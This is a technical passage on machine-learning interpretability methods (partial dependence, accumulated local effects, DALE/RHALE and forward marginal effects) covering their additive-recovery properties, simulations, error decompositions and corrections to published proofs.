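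An M plot with the same bins would average the column of predictions at the right edge within each bin. Those averages are 0.625, 1.5 and 4.5, so the curve rises by 0.875 and then by 3, although the true rise is 1 each time. The rises are wrong because each average comes from different rows, and $x_2^2$ differs between them.

For a single feature, ALE needs two predictions per row, regardless of the number of bins. PD needs one prediction per row for every grid point. With 50 grid points per feature, PD needs 25 times as many predictions as ALE for one feature and 625 times as many for a pair.

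### Why conditional averaging does no harm here

The M plot and the ALE plot average over the same conditional distribution. The M plot averages the predictions, including terms that don't involve $x_1$, while ALE first differentiates the predictions with respect to $x_1$. A function $B$ of the remaining features has $\partial B/\partial x_1 = 0$, which averages to zero under any distribution, so its ALE curve is flat. Because ALE is also linear, it has the additive recovery property.

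Accumulated local effects also recover additive terms exactly. If $f = f_1(x_1) + B(x_2)$, the local effect of $x_1$ is $f_1'(x_1)$ for every case, so averaging leaves it unchanged, and integrating returns $f_1$ up to a constant.

For a smooth $f$, accumulating averaged local effects also gives the PD curve, because the slope of that curve is the average of $\partial f/\partial x_1$ over the marginal distribution of $X_2$. ALE and PD therefore differ only in how they weight local effects. The weights matter only if $x_1$ interacts with other features, so that its local effect varies with them. A method with any other weights would also have additive recovery.

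These results also hold exactly for the estimate. Adding $B$ to the model doesn't change any paired difference, regardless of the number of rows or the width of the bins. If $x_1$ enters additively, every row in a bin gives the same difference, so the running total at $z_m$ is $f_1(z_m) - f_1(z_0)$ with no sampling error. The estimate loses only the shape of the curve inside each bin.

ALE takes differences between neighbouring values, so it needs an order even for categories that have no natural one, such as the districts of a city. Apley and Zhu put categories next to each other if the remaining features have similar distributions in them, which reduces extrapolation. The order can change the effects of a feature that interacts with others, but not those of an additive feature.

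Apley and Zhu prefer to read the ALE curve as a chain of local effects, each of which holds near the cases that produced it. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ are highly correlated, they consider it wrong to infer from the ALE curve of $x_2$ how the outcome would respond if $x_2$ moved over its whole range with $x_1$ fixed, even if $f$ is additive. The value of $f$ would change as the curve shows, but most of those combinations of $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie outside the data, where nobody knows whether $f$ describes the outcome.

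### Pairs of features

For two features, ALE isolates what they do jointly. The building block is a difference of differences. Move $x_1$ from $a$ to $a'$ while $x_2$ is at $b'$, make the same move while $x_2$ is at $b$, and subtract:

$$\left[f(a',b',\cdot)-f(a,b',\cdot)\right]-\left[f(a',b,\cdot)-f(a,b,\cdot)\right].$$

When $x_1$ changes from $a$ to $a'$ and $x_2$ from $b$ to $b'$, the second-order difference is zero for $x_1+x_2^2$ and $(a'-a)(b'-b)$ for $x_1x_2$. The method lays a grid over the two features, averages this difference over the rows in each cell, and adds the averages over all cells up to the point of interest. It then subtracts the resulting surface's own ALE main effects, and finally the mean of what is left, to get the second-order ALE effect.

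The double difference cancels every term that does not contain both features, which is more than additive recovery requires. The second-order effect of $x_1$ and $x_2$ therefore excludes $x_1x_3$ as well as $x_3^2$.

Apley and Zhu show such an effect for a neural network fitted to 17,393 hours of data to predict hourly bike rentals in Washington. The second-order effect of the hour and the weather ranges from about $-50$ to $+60$ rentals, almost as wide a range as that of the weather's main effect. Bad weather reduces rentals most at rush hour. Around midnight, the second-order effect increases as the weather gets worse, but adding the main effects back shows that worse weather still reduces rentals at every hour.

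Correlated features leave many cells of the grid empty, and the software fills each empty cell with a weighted average of the values in the nearest occupied cells. This adds no foreign terms, because those values are themselves averages of double differences. Apley and Zhu show that the value chosen for an empty cell outside the convex hull of the data (the smallest convex region containing all the points) does not change the second-order effect inside the hull.

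### The general result

The first section mentioned Apley and Zhu's recovery result for interactions. In symbols, if $f$ is a sum of terms with at most $k$ features each and $J$ is a set of exactly $k$ features, then

$$f_{J,ALE}(x_J) = f_J(x_J) + \text{functions of fewer features from } J.$$

The proof of additive recovery uses properties of the operators that compute ALE effects, but the argument is short. The calculation starts by differencing $f$ once in each of the $k$ features in $J$. Every term of $f$ other than $f_J$ has at most $k$ features and a different feature set, so it lacks at least one feature in $J$. Differencing in that feature removes the term before any averaging.

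The term $f_J$ itself does not depend on the remaining features, so averaging leaves its differences as they are. Adding them up over the grid makes the intermediate values cancel. For two features and a grid that starts at the corner $(a,b)$, the sum is

$$f_J(x_1,x_2) - f_J(a,x_2) - f_J(x_1,b) + f_J(a,b).$$

The first term is the one to recover, and the others depend on at most one feature. The centring steps also subtract only functions of fewer features, which completes the argument.

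The theorem covers only the highest order of interaction in $f$. If $f$ contains interactions between pairs of features, the theorem does not cover main effects, although additive recovery still applies to them.

ALE effects of all orders add up to the prediction function. With two features,

$$f(x_1,x_2) = E[f] + f_{1,ALE}(x_1) + f_{2,ALE}(x_2) + f_{12,ALE}(x_1,x_2).$$

With more features, the decomposition has one term for every subset. The term for the full set is defined as the prediction function minus all the other terms, so the terms always sum to the prediction function. The more informative property is that the terms do not overlap. Applying the ALE calculation for a set $J$ to the term for $J$ leaves that term unchanged, and applying it to any other term gives zero.

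This property also makes the decomposition unique. If another decomposition has the same property, applying the calculation for $J$ to it leaves only its term for $J$. Applying the same calculation to the prediction function gives $f_{J,ALE}$, so the two terms are equal. Only one of the many ways of writing $x_1x_2$ as a sum therefore has this property, and which one depends on the distribution of the features. A later section covers the importance scores that Zhu and Apley went on to build from ALE effects.

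### A product of correlated features

The product $f = x_1x_2$ shows what this dependence on the data does to main effects. Let both features be standard normal with correlation $\rho$. The local effect of $x_1$ is $x_2$, whose mean at $X_1=z$ is $\rho z$. Integrating gives $\rho x_1^2/2$ plus a constant, and since $X_1^2$ has mean 1, the centred curve is

$$f_{1,ALE}(x_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\rho\,(x_1^2-1).$$

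The PD curve is $x_1E[X_2] = 0$. The centred M curve is $\rho(x_1^2-1)$, twice the ALE curve, because here the model's slope in $x_1$ and the shift in $X_2$ contribute equally to the M curve.

By symmetry, the ALE main effect of $x_2$ is $\rho(x_2^2-1)/2$. The second-order effect is $x_1x_2 - \rho(x_1^2+x_2^2)/2$, and the mean prediction is $\rho$. The two main effects, the second-order effect and the mean add up to $x_1x_2$, which confirms the factor of one half. PD gives $x_1x_2$ for the joint term, so both methods recover the interaction up to functions of single features.

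Neither main effect contains a term that depends only on other features. The parabola comes entirely from the interaction, so additive recovery gives no basis for choosing between the parabola and the flat line.

Apley and Zhu slightly favour the parabola. If $\rho$ is large and positive, cases with positive $x_1$ mostly have positive $x_2$, so raising $x_1$ raises their prediction. Raising $x_1$ lowers the prediction for cases with negative $x_1$. A function that falls and then rises describes this better than a flat line, and one might argue that ALE is more revealing. But they call the debate "largely academic", because nobody should interpret main effects alone when there is a strong interaction.

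The parabola is harder to interpret over longer distances because each stretch of it describes different cases. At $\rho=0.9$, it rises by 1.8 between $x_1=0$ and $x_1=2$. Cases near $x_1=0$ have an average $x_2$ of 0, so moving them to $x_1=2$ would change their predictions by 0 on average. Cases near $x_1=2$ have an average $x_2$ of 1.8, so moving them from $x_1=0$ to $x_1=2$ would raise their predictions by 3.6 on average. Neither average matches the curve's rise of 1.8. A difference between two points on a PD curve is always an average over the same population, although many of the feature combinations it uses may be unrealistic.

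An analyst might also object that the ALE curve changes when only the data change. In Grömping's model from the previous section, $f = 200 + x_1 - 0.5x_2 + 0.1x_1x_2$, the PD curve of $x_2$ is a line of slope 0.5 at every correlation. The slope of the ALE curve works out as

$$0.5 + 0.04\,\rho\,(x_2-50).$$

At correlation 0.9, the slope of the ALE curve increases from 0.14 at $x_2=40$ to 0.86 at $x_2=60$, and at correlation $-0.9$ it decreases from 0.86 to 0.14. The PD line is easier to use for learning the formula of $f$ from its plots, but the ALE curve is needed to see how the model responds to small changes in $x_2$ for realistic cases.

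Some papers do treat ALE as the correct answer here. *DALE* (Gkolemis, Dalamagas and Diou, 2022) uses the function $\max(0,\,1-x_1-x_2)$, with $x_1$ uniform between 0 and 1 and $x_2=x_1$. The ALE curve falls with slope $-1$ up to $x_1=0.5$ and is flat after that. The M curve falls twice as fast because it adds the effect of $x_2$. The PD curve is $(1-x_1)^2/2$, which keeps falling until $x_1=1$, and the paper calls this curve incorrect.

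The complaint is fair for the M curve, but the PD curve averages real changes in $f$. For example, at $x_2=0.1$, raising $x_1$ from 0.6 to 0.7 lowers $f$ from 0.3 to 0.2. Such combinations of $x_1$ and $x_2$ do not occur when $x_2=x_1$, so the PD curve is wrong only if the explanation should be limited to combinations that occur in the data.

### Functions that factor

Suppose that $f$ is a product of a function of $x_1$ and a function of the remaining features, $f = u(x_1)\,v(x_2)$. Friedman pointed out in 2001 that PD then recovers $u$ up to a constant factor:

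$$f_{PD}(x_1) = u(x_1)\,E[v(X_2)].$$

This holds under any dependence between the features. The factor may be zero, as it is for $x_1x_2$, in which case the curve is flat and gives no information about $u$.

The slope of the ALE curve is $u'(x_1)\,E[v(X_2)\mid X_1=x_1]$. If the features are independent, the second factor is constant and ALE recovers $u$ up to a scale factor and an additive constant, but it generally does not if they are dependent. For example, when $f = x_1(1+x_2)$ and the features are the normal ones of the running example, the PD curve is the line $x_1$, while the centred ALE curve is $x_1 + 0.45(x_1^2-1)$, which decreases for $x_1$ below about $-1.1$.

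Apley and Zhu doubt that recovering the factor is desirable when the features are dependent. In the example, cases with $x_1$ below $-1.1$ have an average $x_2$ below $-1$. The factor $1+x_2$ is therefore negative on average, and raising $x_1$ lowers the prediction for typical cases in that region, a reversal that the PD line does not show.

When both factors are positive, an analyst can avoid the choice by explaining $\log f$ instead of $f$. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, $\log u + \log v$, and ALE then recovers $\log u$ exactly, however the features depend on each other. Apley and Zhu suggest that the joint effect of the hour and the weather on bike rentals may be multiplicative.

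### A causal reading

The choice between the two main effects may also depend on why the features are correlated. *Causal Perspectives on "Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables"* (Zhao, 2024) connects each curve to a formula from causal inference. PD matches the formula that adjusts for confounders, variables that influence both a treatment and its outcome. ALE accumulates natural direct effects, where each is the effect of changing $x_1$ while $X_2$ stays at the level it would naturally have had before the change.

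When $f$ is known, the assumptions behind this causal interpretation of ALE hold automatically, except the assumption that the relation between $X_1$ and $X_2$ is unconfounded. If a third factor influences both features, ALE still has the additive recovery property, but its curve no longer has this causal interpretation.

A direct effect also depends on which cases it is averaged over. For a feature with values 0 and 1, Zhao averages $f(1,X_2)-f(0,X_2)$ over the cases with $X_1=0$. The bins in Apley and Zhu's estimator include their right edges, so it would average the same difference over the cases with $X_1=1$. The two averages agree if $x_1$ enters additively but can differ if it interacts with $x_2$.

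Zhao's example with random signs shows that whether a term is foreign depends on which quantities count as the inputs of $f$, which an effect plot cannot determine. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be independent and equal to 1 or $-1$ with equal probability, and let the prediction be $X_2$. This is purely a foreign term for $x_1$. Now suppose that $X_2$ was generated as $X_1X_2'$, where $X_2'$ is another random sign independent of $X_1$. As a function of $X_1$ and $X_2'$, the same prediction is an interaction, and flipping $X_1$ while holding $X_2'$ fixed reverses its sign.

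### DALE and RHALE

ALE can still extrapolate if its bins are wide, because it moves every row to the edges of its bin. Gkolemis and colleagues illustrate this with a function that equals $x_1x_2$ only where the two features differ by less than 0.5. If all data lie on the line $x_2=x_1$, a row at $(3,3)$ in a bin from 2 to 4 requires predictions at $(2,3)$ and $(4,3)$, both outside that region. Narrow bins avoid this but may contain too few rows for a stable average.

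Differential accumulated local effects (DALE), an alternative to ALE, evaluates the exact derivative at each data point, averages the derivatives within a bin and multiplies the average by the bin's width. It therefore doesn't need to move data points to the bin edges. Software for neural networks can also compute the derivatives for all features in one pass, whereas ALE needs two artificial data points for each original data point and feature.

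DALE has additive recovery, since a function of the remaining features has derivative zero at every data point. But unlike the ordinary ALE estimate, it does not have exact recovery in a finite sample. Suppose the bin from 0 to 1 for $x_2$ in the running example contains two rows, with $x_2=0.6$ and $x_2=0.8$. The true change in $x_2^2$ across the bin is 1, and the paired differences return 1. The derivatives at the two rows are 1.2 and 1.6, so DALE returns their mean, 1.4. The error averages out over repeated samples if the values are spread uniformly within the bin, and it shrinks as the bins get narrower.

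*RHALE* uses the same derivatives but chooses bins of variable width, searching for bins within which the derivatives vary little and requiring a minimum number of rows in each. Because the bins depend on the model, the method is nonlinear, and the flat-curve test is no longer enough to show additive recovery. The property still holds, since adding a function of the remaining features changes no derivative and therefore neither the bins nor the curve.

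*RHALE* also reports the standard deviation of the local effects around their average. This spread is zero if the feature enters additively, so it can warn of interactions that an average hides. In the paper's first example,

$$0.2x_1 - 5x_2 + 10x_2\cdot 1[x_3>0],$$

the last factor is 1 if $x_3$ is positive and 0 otherwise, and the features are independent and uniform between $-1$ and 1. The slope in $x_2$ is 5 for half of the cases and $-5$ for the other half. The ALE curve of $x_2$ is flat, but the spread of 5 reveals that $x_2$ matters.

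For $x_3$ the same check fails. The derivative with respect to $x_3$ is zero wherever it exists, so both the curve and the spread are zero, and *RHALE* concludes that $x_3$ is unrelated to the output. Yet moving $x_3$ from below zero to above it changes the output by $10x_2$. Paired differences across a bin that contains zero would also average zero, but their standard deviation would be about 5.8. Decision trees are the extreme case because their output changes only in jumps, so DALE and RHALE would draw a flat line for every feature. Those lines would satisfy additive recovery without explaining any of the tree's predictions.

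## A simulation with correlated features

Partial dependence (PD) and accumulated local effects (ALE) both recover an additive term exactly, however strongly the features depend on each other. But this guarantee applies to the fitted model, while analysts often want to learn about the process that produced the data. Apley and Zhu ran two small simulations in which PD curves describe the fitted model correctly but give a poor picture of that process.

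### A tree fitted to points near a line

The first simulation used 200 points drawn uniformly along a segment of the line $x_2 = x_1$, between about 0 and 1, with independent normal noise of standard deviation 0.05 added to both coordinates. The response was the function of the running example, $x_1 + x_2^2$, with no added noise. The two features have a correlation of about 0.97. All the points lie in a thin diagonal strip, which leaves the upper-left and lower-right corners of the square empty.

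They then grew a regression tree and pruned it to 100 leaves, roughly the best size according to cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a model to part of the data and measures its error on the rest. A hundred leaves would normally be far too many for 200 points, but this response has no noise to overfit.

The ALE curves were close to the true effects, a straight line for $x_1$ and a parabola for $x_2$. The M plots, which average predictions conditionally, were nearly identical for the two features because each plot combined the effects of both features. At small feature values, the PD curve was much too high for $x_1$ and much too low for $x_2$.

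The PD errors come from the empty corners. To compute the curve at $x_1 = 0.2$, PD needs predictions at points such as $(0.2, 0.9)$, where the true value is $0.2 + 0.81 = 1.01$. A tree cuts the square into rectangles and predicts the average response of the training points in each one. The rectangle that covers $(0.2, 0.9)$ has training points only near the diagonal. If they are near $(0.9, 0.9)$, the prediction is about 1.71, and if they are near $(0.2, 0.2)$, it is about 0.24. Which points the rectangle includes depends on the order of the splits. In Apley and Zhu's tree, the predictions in the upper-left corner were far too high. ALE moves each row only to the edges of its own bin, so the points it evaluates rarely leave the strip.

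### A spurious interaction

A made-up fitted function shows the mechanism without a tree. Write $\hat f$ for the fitted function and $f$ for the true one, $x_1 + x_2^2$, and suppose that

$$\hat f(x_1,x_2) = x_1 + x_2^2 + 0.5\cdot 1[x_2 - x_1 > 0.3] - 0.5\cdot 1[x_1 - x_2 > 0.3].$$

The last two terms add 0.5 in the upper-left corner and subtract 0.5 in the lower-right one. In the simulated data, $x_2 - x_1$ has a standard deviation of 0.07, so a gap of 0.3 is more than four standard deviations and would almost never appear in a sample of 200 points. No test on such data could distinguish $\hat f$ from $f$, even though only $f$ is additive.

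If both features are uniform between 0 and 1, the corners cover 49% of the square over which PD averages. With narrow bins for ALE, each curve then rises by the following amount as its feature goes from 0 to 1.

| Feature | True effect | PD | ALE | M plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | about 2 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 1.7 | 1 | about 2 |

PD still satisfies additive recovery here, since deleting $x_2^2$ from $\hat f$ would not change the shape of the PD curve for $x_1$. Exact recovery does not apply, because $x_1$ does not enter $\hat f$ additively. The 0.7 missing from the rise in the $x_1$ curve is the average of an interaction that $\hat f$ contains, so the curve is correct as a description of $\hat f$ but not of $f$.

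### Fifty neural networks

In the second simulation, Apley and Zhu added normal noise with standard deviation 0.1 to the response and fitted a neural network with ten hidden nodes. They repeated this with 50 newly simulated data sets. The ALE curves were close to the true line and parabola every time. Many of the PD curves were too inaccurate to be of much use.

In cross-validation, the networks explained between 96.5% and 97.5% of the variance of the response, depending on the data set, which is close to the theoretical limit of 97.2% set by the noise. Cross-validation could not reveal the problem because the test points come from the same strip as the training points.

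ALE succeeded partly because the strip was wide enough. It avoids the corners, but its plot is right only if the model has the right slope in $x_1$ inside the strip. The functions $f$ and $f + 0.5(x_1 - x_2)$ typically differ by 0.035 on the data, about a third of the noise, but the second has slope 1.5 in $x_1$, and both PD and ALE would show that slope. The data distinguish the two functions only through the scatter around the line. With 200 points, if no shape is assumed for the $x_2$ effect, the estimated slope in $x_1$ has a standard error of about 0.1. If the scatter in each coordinate were 0.005 instead of 0.05, the standard error would be about 1, as large as the slope itself, and ALE would accurately plot the model's slope even though the data barely determine it.

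### Does PD assume independence?

Neither the definition of PD nor the proof of exact recovery requires independent inputs, although *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), a survey, describes PD as relying on that assumption. The survey's recommendation to use ALE when inputs are strongly correlated is still sensible. Dependence harms PD by leaving regions without data, where a flexible model may predict almost anything. A regression that has the correct form, with $x_1$ and $x_2^2$ as its inputs, might well predict reliably in the empty corners, as Apley and Zhu point out, and its PD curves would then be fine.

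In *TWICE* (2026), a paper on predicting wages, age and job tenure are correlated, so a PD plot of tenure includes predictions for young workers with very long tenure. The paper adds ALE plots for this reason. It also considers the expected outcome at each value of a feature a more natural target than PD, which need not match it. ALE doesn't estimate that expected outcome either, but the M plot does if the model is accurate.

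With real data, there is usually no true curve to compare with. Apley and Zhu plotted the effect of feeling temperature, which combines temperature with humidity and wind, for the network that predicts hourly bike rentals in Washington. The ALE curve rises up to about 26 °C and then falls, while the PD curve keeps rising, even above 40 °C. They prefer the ALE curve because it agrees with common sense, and they attribute the difference to extrapolation, since feeling temperature is highly correlated with the actual temperature and other features.

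This is weaker evidence than the simulations. The intuition that people cycle less in very hot weather is about days when both temperatures are high. It is little help in judging the model's local effect, which is the effect of changing the feeling temperature while the actual temperature stays fixed.

### Changing the model where there are no data

Baniecki and colleagues derive bounds on how much an effect curve can change when one model replaces another. For PD, the bound is the largest difference between the two models' predictions anywhere in feature space, including at feature combinations that never occur. For an M plot, it is the largest difference within the domain of the data. For ALE, it is the largest difference between the models' slopes within that domain, multiplied by the distance from the start of the curve.

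The made-up function fits this pattern. It differs from the true function by 0.5, but only in the corners. If no data fall in the corners, the bound is zero for the M plot and for ALE with very narrow bins, and 0.5 for the PD curve. Before centring, the PD curve moves by up to 0.35.

Someone trying to mislead an auditor can exploit this. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* shows that altering a model only where data are scarce can hide discrimination from its PD plots while leaving almost all predictions for real cases unchanged. Additive recovery does not prevent this, because the altered model contains the interaction that flattens the curve.

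Low sensitivity also has a drawback. Baniecki and colleagues added random noise to the weights of neural networks for six data sets, one layer after another. PD and M curves changed substantially, but ALE curves often changed much less. They count this as a failed check, because an explanation ought to change when the model's weights are disrupted this way. ALE has the additive recovery property, so the property does not rule out this fault.

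They also changed the data while keeping the model fixed. PD was on average more robust than the M plot, but deliberately chosen changes could still move the curves drastically on a diabetes data set of 768 patients. Their bound for PD limits how much the curve's height can change. If the feature enters the fitted model additively, exact recovery also keeps the curve's shape the same, but this is no longer guaranteed if the model contains interactions with the feature, including spurious ones.

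### Four sources of error

How much of a curve's error comes from the model, and how much from the calculation of the curve? Heiß and colleagues compare the curve estimated from a fitted model with the theoretical curve of the true function. Averaged over training samples and over the samples used to draw the curve, the squared error at each point is

$$(\text{model bias} + \text{estimation bias})^2 + \text{model variance} + \text{estimation variance}.$$

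Model bias is the error that remains after averaging over many training sets. For PD, it equals the average model's prediction error, averaged over the marginal distribution of the remaining features, so it includes errors in the empty corners. For ALE, it accumulates errors in local differences near the data. Estimation bias is the average error in calculating the curve for a fixed model. PD has none if the rows used to calculate the curve were not used in training. ALE can have some because its bins have a finite width and may be empty.

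Model variance measures how much the curve changes when one refits the model to a new training sample. Estimation variance measures how much a fixed model's curve depends on the rows used to draw it.

A PD curve averages one curve per row, each showing how that row's prediction changes with the feature of interest. Without interactions, these curves are parallel and centring makes them identical, so the centred PD curve has no estimation variance. With interactions, the curves still differ after centring, and the variance of their average is proportional to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of rows.

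ALE's estimation variance also comes only from interactions, provided that no bin is empty. But ALE averages within bins, so with $K$ equally filled bins each average uses only $n/K$ rows, and the errors accumulate along the curve. With 100 bins, 1,250 rows give about 12 per bin, and 250 rows give 2 or 3. For a smooth model, narrower bins make the differences within each bin smaller, which compensates for the fewer rows. The jumps in a tree model's predictions do not shrink with the bins, so the variance is greatest for tree models.

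### Simulated errors

Heiß and colleagues tested this on three functions. In the one with correlated features,

$$f = x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_2^2 + x_1x_2,$$

The features $x_1$ and $x_2$ are standard normal with correlation 0.9, and two further features have no effect. The simulation uses a spline model, which adds up smooth curves for single features and smooth surfaces for pairs, and XGBoost, which adds up many decision trees. Each model was fitted in a carefully tuned version and a deliberately overfitted version, using 1,250 or 10,000 rows. Every combination was repeated 30 times with new data.

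Because of the interaction, the true curve for $x_2$ is $0.5x_2^2$ for PD and $0.95x_2^2$ for ALE, each up to a constant. The study measures each method against its own true curve. The errors for $x_2$ below are for 10,000 rows, of which 8,000 were used to train the model and 2,000 to draw the curve.

| Model | PD: mean squared error | PD: share due to bias | ALE: mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
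| Splines, tuned | 0.0018 | 27% | 0.0005 |
| Splines, overfitted | 0.2371 | 2% | 0.0017 |
| Boosted trees, tuned | 0.1226 | 96% | 0.0047 |
| Boosted trees, overfitted | 0.2700 | 74% | 0.0780 |

The tuned spline model extrapolates well enough for PD to be accurate, as expected of a smooth model whose form suits the function. The overfitted splines have large variance and little bias, so their PD curves err differently after each refit. The PD curves of the tuned boosted trees have nearly the same error every time. Extra data do little to reduce this error, because new rows come from the same distribution and seldom land in the corners. Going from 1,250 to 10,000 rows reduced the trees' PD error from 0.1666 to 0.1226, while their ALE error fell from 0.0386 to 0.0047.

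ALE can have a larger error than PD, even with correlated features. For overfitted boosted trees with 1,250 rows, of which 250 were used to draw the curve, the error for $x_2$ was 0.6017 with ALE and 0.3888 with PD. Estimation variance made up about 70% of the variance for ALE and less than 1% for PD.

With independent features, PD and ALE have the same true curve, and PD was often more accurate. On a standard benchmark function with independent features, the tuned boosted trees with 1,250 rows had an error of 0.0245 for PD and 0.0770 for ALE on a feature with a purely linear effect.

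The same benchmark shows again that these guarantees concern the fitted model. PD would have no estimation variance for $x_4$ if the fitted model, like the true function, had no interactions involving that feature. For the overfitted boosted trees, the variance was 0.0150, about the same as the 0.0146 for $x_1$, which does interact in the true function. The trees had probably learned interactions with $x_4$ that do not exist. When Heiß and colleagues applied PD to the true function instead, the error for $x_4$ was negligible at every sample size from ten to a million.

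### Training data, holdout data or cross-validation

Practitioners disagree about whether to compute effect curves on training or holdout data. Some prefer holdout data because an overfitted model might give a biased curve on its own training data. Heiß and colleagues cannot rule out such a bias in theory, but it was negligible in their simulations. Sample size mattered more. For the overfitted boosted trees with 1,250 rows, the variance of the ALE curve for $x_1$ was 0.1012 on training data and 0.5281 on the smaller holdout set.

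They therefore consider training data safe and often preferable. For models that may overfit, they suggest cross-validation, which fits five models, computes each model's curve on the fifth of the data left out of its training, and averages the five curves. This reduced the variance of the PD curve for $x_1$ from 0.0817 on training data to 0.0505. Their evidence covers two kinds of model and functions of only a few features.

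Averaging over five models suits an analyst who is studying the process behind the data, but a regulator checking one credit model needs that model's curve, which the average may not describe. None of the three choices solves the problem of extrapolation. For the tuned boosted trees with 10,000 rows, the bias of the PD curve for $x_1$ was 0.414 with training data, 0.420 with holdout data and 0.422 with cross-validation.

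## Forward marginal effects

Partial dependence (PD) and accumulated local effects (ALE) build curves by averaging changes in prediction over many cases. A forward marginal effect (FME) is one such change for a single case. An analyst takes an observation $x$, chooses the features of interest $S$ and a step $h_S$ for them, and compares two predictions:

$$\text{FME} = f(x_S + h_S,\, x_{-S}) - f(x_S,\, x_{-S}).$$

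In the earlier price model, an 80-square-metre flat 5 kilometres from the centre has a predicted price of 280 thousand euros. Adding 10 square metres raises the prediction to 315 thousand, so the FME is 35 thousand. If the flat is also one kilometre closer to the centre, the prediction is 334 thousand and the FME of the joint step is 54 thousand. The FME is a single number however many features change, whereas a curve or surface becomes unreadable with more than two.

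For a categorical feature, the step replaces the observed category with a chosen one, so the FME is zero for cases already in the chosen category.

*fmeffects* (Löwe, Scholbeck and colleagues, 2023) presents an R package that computes forward marginal effects (FMEs) and applies it to a random forest that predicts daily bike rentals in Washington. For one day at 8 °C, raising the temperature by 5 °C adds 2,699 rentals to the prediction, but the average FME for the same step is only 307 rentals.

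### Finite steps and derivatives

In econometrics, "marginal effect" usually means the derivative of the prediction with respect to a feature. Like FMEs, derivatives have additive recovery (SLDS LMU, *Marginal Effects*, lecture slides).

The derivative and the FME differ when $f$ is curved. A derivative equals the effect of a one-unit increase exactly only for straight lines, though analysts tend to read it that way in general. In the running example, $f = x_1 + x_2^2$, the derivative for $x_2$ at 0.5 is 1, while raising $x_2$ from 0.5 to 1.5 adds 2 to the prediction. Scholbeck and colleagues prefer the FME because it is always the exact change in the prediction for the stated step.

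The derivatives of a decision tree are zero almost everywhere, so DALE and RHALE fail on trees, but an FME can capture a jump when its step crosses one. In the earlier tree that counts how many of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are positive, a step of 1 in $x_1$ gives an FME of 1 for cases with $x_1$ between $-1$ and 0, which cross the split, and 0 for all others. If $x_1$ is standard normal, about 34% of cases cross, so the average FME is 0.34. With a step of 0.1, about 4% cross and the average is 0.04. Divided by the step size, these averages are 0.34 and 0.40, while the average derivative is 0.

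### The proof for one feature

Collect all terms of $f$ that involve $x_j$ in a function $A$ and all the others in a function $B$. Then

$$\text{FME} = \left[A(x_j+h, x_{-j}) + B(x_{-j})\right] - \left[A(x_j, x_{-j}) + B(x_{-j})\right] = A(x_j+h, x_{-j}) - A(x_j, x_{-j}).$$

The proof involves no averaging, so the distribution of the features is irrelevant.

Scholbeck and colleagues prove the same result with $A$ split into a main effect and a sum of interactions. Their write-up has two small slips, neither of which affects the theorem. They define $B$ as a function of only the features that do not interact with $x_j$, which leaves no place for the term $x_2^2$ in $x_1x_2 + x_2^2$. They also describe the difference as a function of $x_j$ alone, although the formula that follows contains the features that interact with $x_j$.

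### The proof for several features

The proof for several features has a larger gap. In their 2022 preprint, Scholbeck and colleagues write the prediction function as

$$f(x) = \sum_{K\subseteq S,\;K\neq\emptyset} g_K(x_K) + \Theta(x_{-S}),$$

a sum of terms within $S$ plus a function of the features outside it. With three features and $S=\{1,2\}$, a full decomposition is

$$f = g_0 + g_1 + g_2 + g_{12} + g_3 + g_{13} + g_{23} + g_{123}.$$

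The preprint's formula can include the first five terms (the constant can go into $\Theta$) but not $g_{13}$, $g_{23}$ or $g_{123}$, which combine a feature that changes with one that stays fixed. It therefore covers only functions in which the two groups do not interact. For such functions, all cases with the same $x_S$ have the same FME.

The repair is short. Let $C(x_S, x_{-S})$ be the sum of the missing terms, each of which contains at least one feature from $S$ and at least one from outside. The FME becomes

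$$\sum_{K\subseteq S,\;K\neq\emptyset}\left[g_K(x_K+h_K) - g_K(x_K)\right] + C(x_S+h_S, x_{-S}) - C(x_S, x_{-S}).$$

The function $\Theta$ still cancels, and the remaining terms all involve a feature of interest. The theorem is therefore true, but the preprint's formula for the FME is wrong whenever the groups interact. For example, let $f = x_1 + x_2^2 + x_3^2 + x_1x_3$ and move $x_1$ and $x_2$ by one unit each, starting from $(0,1,2)$. The prediction rises by 6, from 5 to 11, but the preprint's formula gives 4. The terms within $S$ account for 4 of the actual rise and the interaction $x_1x_3$ for the other 2, while $x_3^2$ contributes nothing.

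The 2024 journal version has the same gap. In its appendix, Scholbeck and colleagues corrected the theorem statement, where the preprint had $x_S$ in place of $x_{-S}$, but kept the incomplete decomposition in the proof.

A joint step can also reveal interactions between the features it changes. Subtracting the two single-feature FMEs from the joint FME gives the difference of differences on which second-order ALE effects are based. For the flat, it is $54 - 35 - 18 = 1$ thousand euros, which comes entirely from the product of area and distance. In the bike data, raising the temperature by 5 °C adds 307 rentals on average, lowering humidity by 10 percentage points adds 108, and doing both adds 414. Löwe and colleagues conclude that, on average, the two changes do not interact. Individual days may still show interactions, because positive and negative ones can cancel in the average. For example,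 the difference of differences for $x_1x_2x_3$ is $h_1h_2x_3$, which averages to zero if $x_3$ has mean zero.

### Simulations

Scholbeck and colleagues illustrate the property with a function of $x_1$ that equals $x_1$ below zero and $5\sin(2x_1)$ at zero and above. They include a second feature, $x_2$, once by adding it to this function and once by multiplying the function by it, and compute FMEs for a step of 2 in $x_1$. They use the true functions and fit no model, so the example could not have refuted the theorem.

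| Start | $x_2$ added | $x_2$ multiplied in |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1=-3$ | 2 | $2x_2$ |
| $x_1=1$ | −5.94 | $-5.94\,x_2$ |

The FME is the same at every value of $x_2$ in the additive version, but it varies with $x_2$ and changes sign in the multiplicative version. Additive recovery allows this because the whole multiplicative function is an interaction.

They also move both features, $x_1$ by 2 and $x_2$ by 3, and write that the FMEs of the additive function now vary with $x_2$. Their formula contradicts this because $x_2$ enters with slope 1, so moving it by 3 adds exactly 3 to every FME. The FMEs would vary with $x_2$ only if its term were nonlinear.

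A test with a fitted model used Friedman's regression problem, a standard benchmark with ten independent features that are uniform between 0 and 1. Only five of them matter:

$$y = 10\sin(\pi x_1x_2) + 20(x_3-0.5)^2 + 10x_4 + 5x_5.$$

Scholbeck and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases without noise and trained a support vector machine on them. Here, this model fits a smooth function based on similarity to the training cases. They then moved one feature at a time by 0.1.

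| Feature | Average FME of the fitted model | True value |
|---|---|---|
| $x_4$ | 0.92 | 1 |
| $x_5$ | 0.46 | 0.5 |
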